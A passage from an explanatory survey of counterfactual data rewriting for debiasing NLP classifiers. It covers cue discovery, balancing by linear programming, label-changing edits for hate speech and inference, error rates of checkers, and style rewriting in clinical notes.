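ICD finds the cue without a person having to name it, using a method from *Causal-Guided Active Learning for Debiasing Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2024). The method looks for pairs of examples that have different correct answers but nearly identical hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers the model has computed to represent a text by the time it reaches the last word. In such a pair, the model may have encoded something the texts share that does not determine the answer.

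Du and colleagues keep a pair only if the model gives both texts the same answer, which is right for one and wrong for the other, and assigns a low probability to the correct answer on the one it gets wrong. This removes examples that the model cannot handle. They then keep the entries where the two hidden states agree, set the rest to zero, compress the result to two numbers and group similar pairs into clusters. Finally, GPT-4 reads the pairs in each cluster and describes what they have in common.

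On a set of chatbot comparisons, this procedure showed that the position, length and formatting of the answers influenced the model. Earlier researchers had identified these three biases separately. The procedure also recovered seven of the nine kinds of stereotype in BBQ, a set of questions about social groups. On MNLI, it proposed speculative language in the hypothesis, such as "perhaps" or "possibly", as a cue, which Du and colleagues had not seen reported.

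These descriptions are hypotheses about the model. Two sentences can have similar hidden states because they mean nearly the same thing, even if they differ in one decisive detail, such as who visited whom. A cluster of such pairs may not reflect a cue. The method also needs access to hidden states and probabilities, so it can't be used on closed models. Before calculating information gain, someone must decide whether each text fits a description such as "speculative language". Counting "unforgettable" as a negation, for instance, changes both the measured gain and the number of rewrites.

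Du and colleagues used the discovered cues only in prompts. Telling Llama 2 13B to ignore them raised its accuracy on HANS from 52.9% to 55.5%. Including examples on which the cue misleads the model gave 59.3% on HANS, compared with 53.1% for ordinary examples, but accuracy on MNLI fell from 66.1% to 64.1%. Sun and colleagues consider this kind of suppression insufficient, so they change the training data.

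### Choosing how many examples to rewrite

Once it has a cue, ICD solves a linear programme to find the smallest number of rewrites that makes each answer equally common at every cue value. The unknowns are how many examples with each answer should move from one cue value to another. A further constraint is that no group can lose more examples than it has.

For the film reviews, let a be the number of positive reviews that gain a negation and c the number of negative reviews that lose one. Balance requires

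100 + a = 300 − c,

so a + c = 200. Giving every review a copy with the opposite cue value would also remove the gain, but it would take 1,000 edits. Because ICD leaves 800 reviews as they were, most of the training text still reads as people wrote it.

The minimum number of edits does not determine which reviews to edit. Adding 200 negations to positive reviews, deleting 200 from negative reviews, and doing 100 of each all take 200 edits, but they may not be equally safe. Changing "not good" to "bad" is easier than adding a negation to warm praise. Editing only positive reviews also puts every rewrite, and so any trace of machine writing, under one label. A programme could penalise harder edits more, though someone would first have to estimate how often each kind fails.

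### Making the rewrites

The model that will later be trained on the data also rewrites it. Its prompt contains a few worked examples of the edit (few-shot prompting), followed by the text to change. In one edit from the paper, "remembering" becomes "cannot forget", which adds a negation but keeps roughly the same meaning. ICD then checks whether the rewrite has the requested cue value. If not, the model tries again, with a limit of three attempts.

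The limit keeps costs down, but some edits will fail, and information gain can understate how well the cue still predicts the label. Suppose half of the 200 edits fail and the original reviews stay in the data. Negations then occur in 200 positive and 300 negative reviews. Information gain falls by about three-quarters, from 0.12 to 0.03 bits, but 60% of reviews with a negation are still negative. By the statistical test that Gardner and colleagues propose, this share is about 4.5 standard errors from an even split.

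Models can pick up associations of that size. Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI single words as input. For each label, the model's average probability for that label was between 7.9 and 14.7 percentage points higher on the 50 words most strongly tied to it than on the 50 least tied to it. The strongly tied words included ordinary ones such as "for" and "near". One-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

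A more serious weakness is that ICD's checker tests the cue but not the answer. "Cannot forget" is stronger than "remember", since a person who remembers a trip may still be able to forget it. This difference hardly matters in a film review, but it can change the label in an inference task. For example, the premise "She remembers the trip" entails the hypothesis "She remembers the trip". If the rewriter edited only the hypothesis, to "She cannot forget the trip", the correct label would become "neutral", but the example would still be labeled "entailment".

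Information gain cannot reveal such mistakes because it is calculated from the recorded labels. If the rewriter changed "I enjoyed it" to "I did not enjoy it" in all 200 positive reviews and kept the positive label, the gain would still be zero. Ravuru and Srivastava found wrong labels in 6 in 100 edits even after a checker had approved their meaning. At that rate, 12 of the 200 new examples would be mislabeled.

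### Results with Llama and Gemma

Sun and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each of five data sets and balanced one cue per task. They used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, both to rewrite the examples and as the model to be trained. They also trained Gemma2-9B, an open model of similar size from Google, to test whether the approach works on another model. The table compares the results, in percent, for Llama trained on the original examples and Llama trained on ICD's version.

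| Test | Original data | ICD | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 71.2 | 75.2 | +4.0 |
| HANS | 69.4 | 72.3 | +2.9 |
| PAWS | 62.2 | 65.3 | +3.1 |
| MNLI | 84.3 | 83.8 | −0.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 44.7 | 52.8 | +8.1 |

HANS and PAWS give the most direct evidence because in many of their pairs, relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer. Gains of about 3 points suggest that Llama relied on overlap somewhat less, though it still got more than a quarter of HANS wrong. The small loss on MNLI fits this explanation, since the usual cues still help there. They also help on SNLI, so the gain there is harder to interpret.

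The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. This gain is also the hardest to attribute to balancing the cue, because the benchmark covers many unrelated false beliefs. Fine-tuning can damage a model's existing knowledge, and the gain might come from rewritten data doing less of that damage. As with RAZOR, a comparison with plain paraphrasing would help separate the two explanations.

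HANS scores also need careful interpretation. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) tested RoBERTa-large on pairs with high word overlap but no entailment. The model got 56.2% of such pairs right in HANS and 93.6% in MNLI. The HANS pairs also require understanding passive sentences and adverbs such as "probably", which are rare in MNLI. A higher HANS score may therefore come partly from a better grasp of grammar.

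RAZOR, one of the baselines, slightly lowered performance on paraphrase data, both on PAWS and on MRPC, a collection of sentence pairs from news stories. This is weak evidence against RAZOR, because Yang and colleagues designed it for training small classifiers and Sun and colleagues had to adapt it to instruction data. A different adaptation might have done better. Still, RAZOR's score doesn't directly measure the cue in paraphrase data, which is the overlap between the two sentences.

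All of this requires access to the training data and the means to retrain the model. Matton and colleagues need only the trained model. They edit each text at prediction time and take a weighted average of the model's predictions over the edited versions. Their combined method, Select-CTTA, performs almost as well as models fine-tuned on balanced data. But the ideal weights depend on how cue and label were correlated in the training data, which generally can't be inferred from the trained model and unlabelled texts.

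### Two balanced cues can still give away the answer

Suppose the film reviews have a second cue, length, and the 1,000 reviews divide as follows:

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| With a negation | 250 positive | 250 negative |
| Without a negation | 250 negative | 250 positive |

Half the reviews with a negation are positive, and so are half the long ones. Each cue alone has an information gain of zero, so ICD would not rewrite anything. But together the two cues determine the label, for a gain of 1 bit. A model could learn the rule "long with a negation, or short without one, means positive" without using the reviewers' opinions.

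Real data will rarely be this extreme, but editing one cue can easily change another. For example, replacing "remembering" with "cannot forget" adds a negation to a positive review but also makes the review slightly longer. Sun and colleagues balanced one cue per task, so they could not have corrected such a side effect.

Balancing could be extended to combinations of cues, but ten cues with two values each have 1,024 combinations, which leaves about ten examples for each in a set of 10,000. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, describe a deeper problem using a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once under each label, but a model could still memorise the four phrases and then misjudge "not very good" because it contains "very good". Balancing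 the word pairs as well would mean labelling "not bad" positive half the time and negative the other half, even though the combination of words is what gives the phrase its meaning. Balancing every combination of words would therefore leave the model nothing to learn.

Information gain cannot distinguish these two cases, because in both the reviews and the four phrases it is zero for each feature alone and 1 bit for the pair. Someone has to know that "bad" should reverse the effect of a negation and that length should not.

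### Zero gain does not make negation irrelevant

The same knowledge of the task matters even for a single cue. Joshi and colleagues distinguish features that have no bearing on the label, such as the name of a film's director, from features that are necessary but not sufficient, such as negation. For example, a reader needs the "not" to tell that the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts the hypothesis that the differential will not grow. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, illustrates this with a small artificial grammar of reviews. If reviewers negate half of their sentences under each label, neither the negation nor the adjective predicts the sentiment on its own, but changing either one still reverses it.

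Balanced data should therefore teach a model to combine negation with the rest of the text, but whether it does depends on the examples. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI pairs with high word overlap and equal numbers of each label, then tested it on pairs with low overlap. Although overlap did not correlate with the label in training, the model did poorly, especially on entailment. When they repeated the experiment with a meaningless cue, two exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis, performance hardly differed between pairs with and without the cue.

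Low-overlap pairs often require world knowledge that the high-overlap pairs did not. ICD has a similar problem if the rewriter keeps reusing a few phrases. Two hundred positive reviews containing "cannot forget" or "not bad" would balance the count, but they would teach a model little about a positive review that says "I did not expect to cry".

### Equal frequencies and real ones

A cue can be independent of the answer even when one answer is more common than the other. Suppose a data set contains 900 ordinary messages and 100 abusive ones, and a phrase occurs in 30% of each. The phrase gives no information about whether a message is abusive, although it appears in 270 ordinary messages and only 30 abusive ones. Edits that change only the phrase leave the totals at 900 and 100, so making the two answers equally common both with and without the phrase would require adding, deleting or relabelling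 messages. As Eisenstein notes, the argument of Gardner and colleagues requires only independence, so equal frequencies are an extra assumption. A model trained on equal numbers would also tend to overestimate how many real messages are abusive.

The association between cue and answer may also be real. People may write "not good" more often than "not bad", which would make negations more common in negative reviews everywhere. Among the original 1,000 reviews, those with a negation were three times as likely to be negative as positive. If future reviews follow the same pattern, an otherwise ambiguous review with a negation has a 75% chance of being negative. After balancing, the model would learn to estimate 50%. Schwartz and Stanovsky defend such defaults because readers constantly use them to fill in what a text leaves out. The case for ICD is strongest when the association comes from annotators'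 habits or is likely to change between training and use.

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used GPT-5-mini to rewrite SNLI premises so that the same hypothesis took a different label. The share of contradictions among test hypotheses containing "nobody is" fell from 100% to 50%. But this also unbalanced the labels. Every neutral pair received an entailed or contradicted counterpart, and the rewriting produced no new neutral pairs, so the neutral share dropped from a third to a sixth.

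When ELECTRA, a small model, was trained further on these pairs alone, its accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples fell from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in an equal number of randomly chosen original pairs, redrawn on each pass through the data, limited the fall to 88.4%. With either form of training, the model got both members of a test pair right 81.0% of the time, up from 63.5%. Most of the 5.3-point loss was therefore avoidable without making the model rely more on the cue. The test pairs came from the same rewriting process as the training pairs, so the 17.5-point gain may come partly from learning patterns in GPT-5-mini's edits.

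### Cues that belong to the facts

A rewriter can add a negation without changing a text's meaning because English has several ways to express most thoughts. Rewording can't change some other cues, such as the popularity of a person the text mentions. If the text mentions Mozart, the rewriter can only change this cue by naming somebody else.

The answer to "Did Mozart live past the age of 60?" is "no", since he died at 35. A rewriter could replace Mozart with a less famous contemporary, Antonio Salieri, to lower the subject's popularity. But Salieri lived to 74, so the recorded answer would be wrong, and a check of the cue alone would still accept the rewrite. Substituting Juan Crisóstomo de Arriaga, who died at 19, would preserve the answer. However, choosing him requires knowing how long an obscure composer lived, the kind of fact a language model is least likely to get right. If the model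 being trained is also the rewriter, it would then train on its own mistake.

Using an invented composer would avoid the false biography, but the question would have no answer unless the rewriter also supplied a passage stating his age. With that passage, the example would test reading rather than recall. For questions about real people, a safer way to balance popularity is to take new questions and answers from a reliable database.

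## Hate speech and inference: rewrites meant to change the label

Unlike ICD's rewriter, which must preserve the correct answer, a label-changing rewrite must make a different answer correct. Suppose a data set contains the sentence "Women are inferior", labelled sexist, and an editor adds "Women are underpaid", labelled not sexist. The word "women" now appears under both labels, so a classifier cannot use it to tell the two sentences apart.

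The effect is exact in a simple classifier that adds up one weight per word and calls a text sexist if the total is high enough. The weights of the shared words cancel, which leaves

score(original) − score(edit) = w("inferior") − w("underpaid").

Training can separate the two sentences only by changing the weights of the words that differ. Larger models combine words in more complicated ways, but such pairs also push them to rely on the words that differ. This works only if the edit changed the correct label.

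### People and models as editors

Human editors had made such pairs for film reviews and inference by 2019. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, tested whether language models could replace them in detecting sexism and hate speech. The human edits came from earlier projects, in which crowd workers had edited sexist messages and experts had edited both hateful and harmless ones. Three models edited the same messages:

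- Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 trained to make general-purpose edits such as negations and word swaps, whether or not they change a particular label;
- Flan-T5 large, a small open model that follows instructions;
- ChatGPT, in its GPT-3.5 version.

The earlier projects had vetted the human edits, but Sen and colleagues gave every model edit the opposite label without checking it, because checking by hand would have used up much of the labour saved. They then trained RoBERTa classifiers on equal amounts of data. Edits made up half of the hate-speech training data and a quarter of the sexism data, where all the edits changed sexist text to non-sexist text.

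The test sets included held-out messages from the original sources, three sexism sets and four hate-speech sets from elsewhere, and HateCheck, a collection of deliberately difficult cases. Compared with training on unedited messages alone, training with human edits lowered scores on the held-out messages but raised them on almost every set from elsewhere. Human edits worked best for hate speech, and a mixture of human and model edits worked best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits did nearly as well, while those from Flan-T5 and Polyjuice did poorly.

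Human edits outperformed ChatGPT's on hate speech, and the difference was statistically significant in all five training runs. The mixture outperformed ChatGPT's edits on sexism, and that difference was significant in four of five. With tens of thousands of test messages, however, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

To find out why the model edits did worse, two of the researchers labelled 600 of them without seeing the originals. The table's figures for Flan-T5 and Polyjuice are derived from the totals that Sen and colleagues report.

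| Editor | Average words changed, sexism | Average words changed, hate speech | Failed edits, sexism | Failed edits, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.4 | 6.7 | vetted | vetted |
| ChatGPT | 11.6 | 14.5 | 14% | 42% |
| Flan-T5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 79% for the two together | 84% for the two together |
| Polyjuice | 1.7 | 1.7 | (as above) | (as above) |

Sen and colleagues conclude that Flan-T5 and Polyjuice changed too little. But people changed as few words as Flan-T5 did in the sexist messages, so the choice of words must matter more than the number. For example, Flan-T5 turned "Women are more gentle than men" into "Women are less gentle than men", which is still a generalisation about women. The prompt may have contributed, since the version printed for the sexism task is an instruction to remove "hatespeech", with no mention of sexism.

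ChatGPT sometimes refused when asked to make a harmless message hateful. The filter caught only refusals that contained one stock phrase, so others stayed in the training data as examples of hate speech, including one that called for "respect and kindness in all communications".

These failure rates make ChatGPT's second place surprising. If the hand-checked sample is representative, about a fifth of the labels in its hate-speech training data were wrong, because half the data consisted of edits and 42% of those were mislabeled. For Flan-T5 and Polyjuice, the share was about two-fifths. Evidently a classifier can benefit from label-changing rewrites even when many labels are wrong, but only up to a limit.

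### Why a failed edit is worse than a random mistake

A random labelling mistake attaches the wrong label to a whole text. Its influence is spread over all the words in that text, and other mistakes involving other words partly cancel it. A failed edit comes with a near-identical partner that carries the opposite label. In the simple classifier, "Women are more gentle than men" and its edited version differ by

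w("more") − w("less").

The words that express the stereotype are in both sentences, so they can't explain why the labels differ. To fit both labels, the classifier must learn to treat "more" as a stronger sign of sexism than "less", even though this difference is irrelevant to whether a sentence is sexist.

Rewriters also repeat the same edits, which can create new shortcut cues. Suppose 20 messages in a data set of 3,000 contain "less", and ten of them are sexist. If 50 failed edits replace "more" with "less" and are labelled "not sexist", then 60 of the 70 messages with "less" (86%) have that label. By contrast, reversing the labels of 50 randomly chosen messages would affect, on average, fewer than one of the original 20.

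An edit that correctly changes the label can still create a misleading cue if it removes a group's name. For example, ChatGPT rewrote the sexist sentence "Women have more intuition than men" as the non-sexist "People have different levels of intuition regardless of gender", so the word "women" appears only in the sexist version. Sen and colleagues warn that deleting group names in this way can lead a classifier to flag harmless messages that mention those groups.

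### How often newer models succeed

GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 are now old models. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested five open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model edited texts using two prompting methods, and 90 people labelled the edits, 45 for each combination of model, method and data set. An edit counted as successful if people gave it any label other than the original.

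The success rate on sentences from film reviews averaged 58% and ranged from 42% to 73%. On news stories sorted by topic, it averaged 75% and ranged from 62% to 87%. Larger models were not consistently better. With 45 edits in each group, a rate near 58% has a standard error of about 7 points, so many of the differences between models could be due to chance.

On SNLI, human raters judged that every edit had changed the label. That is hard to believe, since the rate was between 42% and 91% when models judged the same edits. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that inserted keywords swayed the human raters. In one news edit, the rewriter tried to turn a baseball report into business news and produced a sentence that no topic label really fits, in which the pitcher Randy Johnson "struck out 14 deals in 8 1/3 quarters".

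Repeated attempts raise the measured success rate. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a BERT classifier labels each edit, and the rewriter receives feedback and tries again until the classifier predicts the target label or the attempts run out. With Llama 3.3 70B as the rewriter, moving from a single request to repeated attempts with several kinds of feedback combined raised the share of edits that changed BERT's prediction from 92% to 100% on film reviews, from 42% to 98% on news stories, and from 40% to 59% on edited SNLI premises.

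These figures measure changes in BERT's prediction, but the correct label may not have changed. If BERT associates "nobody" with contradiction, the easiest way to change its prediction to "contradiction" may be to insert "nobody", regardless of what the sentence then means. A loop that stops as soon as the prediction changes will tend to collect edits that exploit such cues, which is a problem when the aim is to remove them.

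Training results are a better guide to the quality of the edits. The next table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained on the original texts alone or with edits added. A smaller rewriter, OLMo2-7B, made the model edits, and each figure for them is the best result among six kinds of feedback.

| Test | Originals only | With human edits | With model edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, original | 77.9% | 92.7% | 93.1% |
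| Film reviews, edited by people | 50.1% | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| SNLI, original (training edits to hypotheses) | 40.9% | 58.4% | 44.1% |
| SNLI, hypotheses edited by people | 33.9% | 57.0% | 36.9% |

Wang, Wang and Feldhus call the advantage of human edits marginal, which is true for film reviews but not for inference. The human-edited test set favours classifiers trained on human edits, but those classifiers also lead by 14 points on the original SNLI examples.

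Difficulty also depends on which of two labels a text starts with. *Macro* (2026) reports that success rates for rewriting in opposite directions between two labels had an average relative difference of 32% on one multilingual topic-classification dataset and 82% on another. If a checker discards failed rewrites, most of the remaining ones will be in the easier direction, so any traces of machine writing will appear mainly under one label.

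All of these rewriters are weaker than the best models available in late 2026, so the rates may understate what a current model could do. Still, the film-review results show that a model can edit a simple text fluently yet often fail to change its label as intended.

### DISCO: a classifier as the checker

As Kaushik and colleagues' inference pairs showed, rewriting only the premise puts the same hypothesis under different labels. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, made such edits with GPT-3 in four steps:

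1. A parser divides the premise into phrases.
2. GPT-3 receives the premise with one phrase blanked out, together with the hypothesis and the label that should become correct, and fills the blank. The process repeats for every phrase, since nobody knows in advance which one can change the label.
3. Simple rules discard bad candidates, including those that copy the instructions, repeat too much of the other sentence or use negation to reach the new label.
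4. A larger inference model, called the teacher, compares the new premise P′ with the original P.

For a hypothesis H and a target label l′, the teacher calculates

Δ = p(l′ | P′, H) − p(l′ | P, H).

A large value means the edit made the target label much more probable, and DISCO keeps such edits. The teacher could itself rely on negation or word overlap, and DISCO would then keep edits for the wrong reason. The rules in the third step reduce this risk, but only for cues that researchers already know.

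Chen and colleagues asked three crowd workers to label each pair in a random sample of 510, without showing them the originals. The majority agreed with the target label for 83.1% of DISCO's edits and 82.6% of the human edits from Kaushik and colleagues, a negligible difference. By this standard, about one in six of DISCO's accepted edits still had the wrong label. The original label remained correct for about 7% of DISCO's edits, and a third label was correct for another 10%, typically "neutral" where the rewriter had aimed for "contradiction".

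Chen and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on 100,000 SNLI pairs plus DISCO's edits. It averaged 77.5% on seven challenge test sets, compared with 71.0% without the edits. Its score on HANS rose from 65.8% to 70.1%, while adding the much smaller set of human edits instead gave 65.5%. The share of edited pairs in which a model labelled both members correctly rose from 47.1% to 55.2%, averaged over three sets of pairs.

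The gains are broad, but the edits may not be the only cause. The teacher had trained on several inference data sets besides SNLI, including some with deliberately difficult examples, so its choices may have passed on knowledge that SNLI lacks. Training on WANLI, which GPT-3 wrote from scratch and people labelled, gave a far better score on HANS, 89.4%, and adding DISCO's edits lowered it to 87.4%. Adding the edits to WANLI helped on most of the other tests, so neither kind of data is better in general.

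### CoBA: changing the label without a minimal edit

A minimal edit isolates the words that decide the label but adds little variety to the data. *CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) therefore doesn't require edits to be minimal. Its rewrites still change the label and keep the suspected cues, but they may restructure the sentences around those cues.

GPT-4o-mini first breaks a text into triples of subject, predicate and object, such as (I, love, In-N-Out) for "I love In-N-Out". Five classifiers trained on the original data each pick the five words that most affect their decision. Words picked by a majority of the classifiers count as deciding the label, and the other picked words count as possible cues. GPT-4o-mini changes the triples containing deciding words to suit the new label and keeps those containing possible cues. The program shuffles the remaining triples and drops a few, and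 GPT-4o-mini turns the result back into prose.

The vote works well against quirks of a single classifier. In one review of a Nancy Drew film, BERT gave most weight to "Nancy", while other classifiers gave most weight to "enjoyed". But nearly every classifier learns the cues that matter most in a data set. If all five rely on "not", the vote will count it as a word that decides the label. CoBA would then change the cue along with the label, which preserves the link between them.

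Jin and colleagues report higher accuracy on every data set they tried. With BERT, accuracy rose from 91.5% to 95.4% on film reviews and from 82.4% to 91.1% on MNLI. These are ordinary test sets, so the results are weak evidence about how much the model relies on cues.

A better test uses the film reviews that people had edited for Kaushik and colleagues. BERT scored 52.3% without CoBA and 87.2% with it. The first figure is strangely low, because a BERT model trained only on unedited reviews scored 86.1% on such revisions in the original experiment. Compared with that score, the gain is only 1.1 percentage points. AutoCAD, an older method that makes minimal edits, also reached 86.1% in Jin and colleagues' own comparison.

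Another result suggests that much of the benefit on ordinary reviews comes from rewording. When GPT-4o-mini broke the reviews into triples and rebuilt them without changing the triples, BERT reached 94.9%, half a point below the full method. On a hate-speech corpus, CoBA raised the accuracy of DeBERTa, another classifier, from 91.1% to 92.6%. With plain paraphrasing by the same rewriter, DeBERTa reached 92.2%.

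CoBA has no step that checks the new label, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not extensively evaluate the accuracy of the triple edits. Longer rewrites give more chances for error. In one example, a review now labelled positive still complains that the timeline is "screwed up" and that the villain has no motivation. The label is defensible because the reviewer calls the film great overall, but it would have been false if the rewrite had dropped the triple containing that judgement.

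### What a checker leaves behind

The share of false labels after checking depends on three quantities. Let f be the share of edits that fail, c the share of failures that the checker catches, and d the share of good edits that it wrongly discards. The share of false labels among the accepted edits is

f(1 − c) / ( f(1 − c) + (1 − f)(1 − d) ).

If 200 of 1,000 edits fail, a checker that catches 80% of the failures lets 40 through. If it also discards 10% of the 800 good edits, 720 remain, and 40 of the 760 accepted edits have false labels. A checker prone to the same errors as the rewriter might catch only 40% of the failures, which leaves 120 false labels.

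| Checking | False labels kept | Good edits kept | Share of false labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20.0% |
| One checker that catches 80% | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |
| One checker that catches 40% | 120 | 720 | 14.3% |
| Two that catch 80% each, with independent errors | 8 | 648 | 1.2% |
| Two that catch 80% each, but miss the same failures | 40 | 648 | 5.8% |

In the last two rows, both checkers must approve an edit, and each rejects a different tenth of the good edits. When both miss the same failures, adding the second checker makes the results slightly worse, because it rejects more good edits without catching any more failures.

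A better rewriter can reduce false labels as much as a better checker can. If 42% of the edits fail, as ChatGPT's did for hate speech, the checker that catches 80% of failed edits leaves 14% false labels. The weak checker leaves the same percentage when 20% of the edits fail.

Retrying until the checker approves an edit can undo much of the benefit of checking. Suppose that only one attempt in ten succeeds on a difficult text, and that the checker accepts 90% of good edits and 20% of failed ones. Each attempt then has a 9% chance of producing an accepted good edit (0.1 × 0.9) and an 18% chance of producing an accepted failed one (0.9 × 0.2), so two-thirds of accepted edits are failures. The text has a 27% chance of entering the training data with one attempt and a 96% chance with up to ten independent attempts. Retrying therefore adds more difficult texts to the data, but most of them have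 false labels.

### Models, people and panels as checkers

A model is the only affordable way to check every edit in a large data set, and the choice of model matters. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues compared 15 judge models with their human raters. Judges that came from a different model family than the rewriter and had not been trained on the data set most often came closest to the human success rates. Even the best judges differed from the human raters by 22.8 points on average.

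The errors went in both directions. For one set of news edits by Qwen2.5-7B, people found that 80% had changed the label, while a BERT model trained on news topics classified only 31% as changed. For film-review edits by the same model, the figures were 62% by human judgment and 87% by BERT. Filtering with BERT would therefore discard many good news edits and keep many failed review edits. Yet BERT had an F1 score of 95 on ordinary news-topic classification. A classifier trained on the original data has probably learned that data's cues, which makes it unreliable on edits designed to break them.

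The same study trained classifiers on 500 original SNLI pairs and their edits, changing only which model labeled the edits. With labels from a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI, accuracy was 51.9%, lower than the 56.2% for the originals alone. With labels from Mistral-Large, an independent model, it was 65.3%. Labels from the rewriter itself gave 64.5%, so using one model for both jobs did little harm here. On news topics, labels from the BERT model trained on that task gave the best result. No simple rule for choosing the labeling model held across all the tasks.

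Statistics from training can help identify suspicious edits. Sen and colleagues measured how much each text helped a classifier predict its recorded label, compared with having no text. Four of the five lowest-scoring hate-speech edits were refusals from ChatGPT. But a false label will not look suspicious if it fits a cue the classifier has learned. The five highest-scoring edits all contained the word "filthy", and one of them was labeled "hate" although it called the coronavirus a filthy disease and insulted no group.

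People can apply the task's definition directly and don't share a particular model's blind spots, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree. In Wang, Nguyen and colleagues' study, agreement beyond chance was only 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Sen and colleagues' two labellers, who had studied the subject, reached 0.67 for sexism and 0.76 for hate speech before discussing their differences. For inference, the crowd workers rejected one in six human-made edits, which suggests that this task is harder still.

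Román Jaimes used GPT-5-mini to edit premises in SNLI. The phrase "a tall human" appears almost only in neutral hypotheses, because captions rarely mention height. In one edit, GPT-5-mini added "tall" to a premise's description of a man, which made the hypothesis "A tall human standing" an entailment. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged each edit, and the program kept only those that both approved.

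Requiring both judges to agree removes errors that only one of them would make. But one judge here was also the rewriter, and both received the same instructions, which revealed the target label. Seeing that label may have made them more likely to accept it. The human labellers in the audits by Sen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, by contrast, never saw the originals.

The instructions also required both judges to assume that anything not mentioned in the premise was absent from the scene. Under that rule, a premise about a man in front of a class contradicts the hypothesis "A dog is in the room". Most people would call the pair neutral. Román Jaimes defends the assumption as suited to photo captions. But if it is wrong for a given pair, both judges will make the same mistake, as in the last row of the table.

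The same pipeline made the test pairs, so part of the rise in correctly labelled pairs, from 63.5% to 81.0%, could come from the model learning the judges' convention. Román Jaimes also checked the test pairs by hand, which should have removed obvious errors but not disagreements about what counts as neutral.

Confusion with "neutral" also accounts for most of the errors in the audit by Ravuru and Srivastava, although their edits were meant to preserve the label. A human reviewer found the intended label correct in 49 of 50 accepted edits of online comments and 45 of 50 inference pairs. The errors in the inference pairs were subtle shifts from entailment or contradiction to neutral.

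Such an audit combines people and models with little human effort. With 100 accepted edits, the standard error is about 2 percentage points if 5% of the labels are false and 3.5 points if 14% are, so a reviewer can usually tell a good checker from a poor one in a few hours. The reviewer should label the edits without seeing the target label and sample each direction of change separately, because the average error rate can be low even when most edits in one direction fail.

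## Gender in biographies and author style in clinical notes

Researchers can identify some cues before training begins, such as the gender of the person in a biography or the style of the clinician who wrote a medical note. They can then instruct the rewriter to change that cue, for example by turning a biography of a man into one of a woman, but the rewriter must keep the evidence for the label unchanged.

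### How the cue and the label become linked

*Causal-structure Driven Augmentations for Text OOD Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) describes how writing style becomes linked to diagnosis in clinical notes. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning data unlike the training data.) A patient's condition shapes what a note contains, and the clinician who writes it shapes the phrasing. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to particular clinicians rather than assigning them at random, so a classifier can learn to recognise the clinician instead of the disease. What it learns about style is useless or misleading at another hospital, where other people write the notes.

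Biographies have the same structure. Occupation shapes the description of a person's work, gender shapes the names and pronouns, and the two are correlated in the training data. Feder and colleagues and Matton and colleagues assume that the label affects the text only through the relevant content, and that only the link between label and cue changes between training and use. Under these assumptions, a classifier that uses only the relevant content is equally accurate however that link changes, and no other classifier has better worst-case accuracy. One way to get such a classifier is to train on data in which every cue value is equally common under every label.

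### Rewriting a note as another clinician

Ideally, the training data would include every clinician's version of each patient's note, with the diagnosis the same across a patient's versions. Only one version of each note exists, so Feder and colleagues estimate the others.

Imitating a clinician's style from notes alone is risky. Suppose one clinician mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the reading, while another rarely does. A model imitating the first clinician may invent a high reading for a healthy patient because it treats a fact about the clinician's patients as part of the clinician's style. Feder and colleagues therefore use auxiliary data, such as medications, laboratory results and vital signs, to find comparable patients.

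This works only if the records capture everything that affects both who writes the note and what it contains. If a senior doctor takes the frailest patients and the records don't reflect frailty, descriptions of frailty will look like part of that doctor's style.

Feder and colleagues propose two methods. In the prompting method, a language model receives a note and other notes that the target clinician wrote about similar patients with the same diagnosis, then rewrites the original note in that clinician's style.

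The other method changes no text. It works with embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent each note. Clinicians write progress notes during a patient's stay and a discharge summary at the end. To estimate how another clinician would have summarised patient A's stay, the method finds a similar patient B whose last progress note came from the same clinician as A's, but whose discharge summary came from the other clinician. It then calculates

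estimated summary for A = progress note for A + (summary for B − progress note for B).

Economists call this approach difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two patients' notes would have changed in the same way under the same clinician. If patient B caught an infection after the progress note, the difference includes the infection and carries it over to patient A. The result is a list of numbers, so nobody can spot the infection by reading it.

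A person can read a prompted rewrite and notice what it leaves out, as an example published by Feder and colleagues shows. GPT-4 wrote an invented discharge summary for a 58-year-old man with pneumonia and a history of hypertension, then rewrote it in a different doctor's style. The new version keeps the pneumonia and the drug doses but omits the hypertension and the chest X-ray findings. If the task is to list the patient's conditions, the rewrite is missing one of the correct answers.

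A terse doctor might really have left out the hypertension. In that case, style determines which facts a note includes, and no rewriter could change the style without changing which facts are included.

### When rewriting beats reweighting

Reweighting also removes the link between clinician and condition, without inventing any text. Each note receives the weight

P(label) · P(cue) / P(label, cue),

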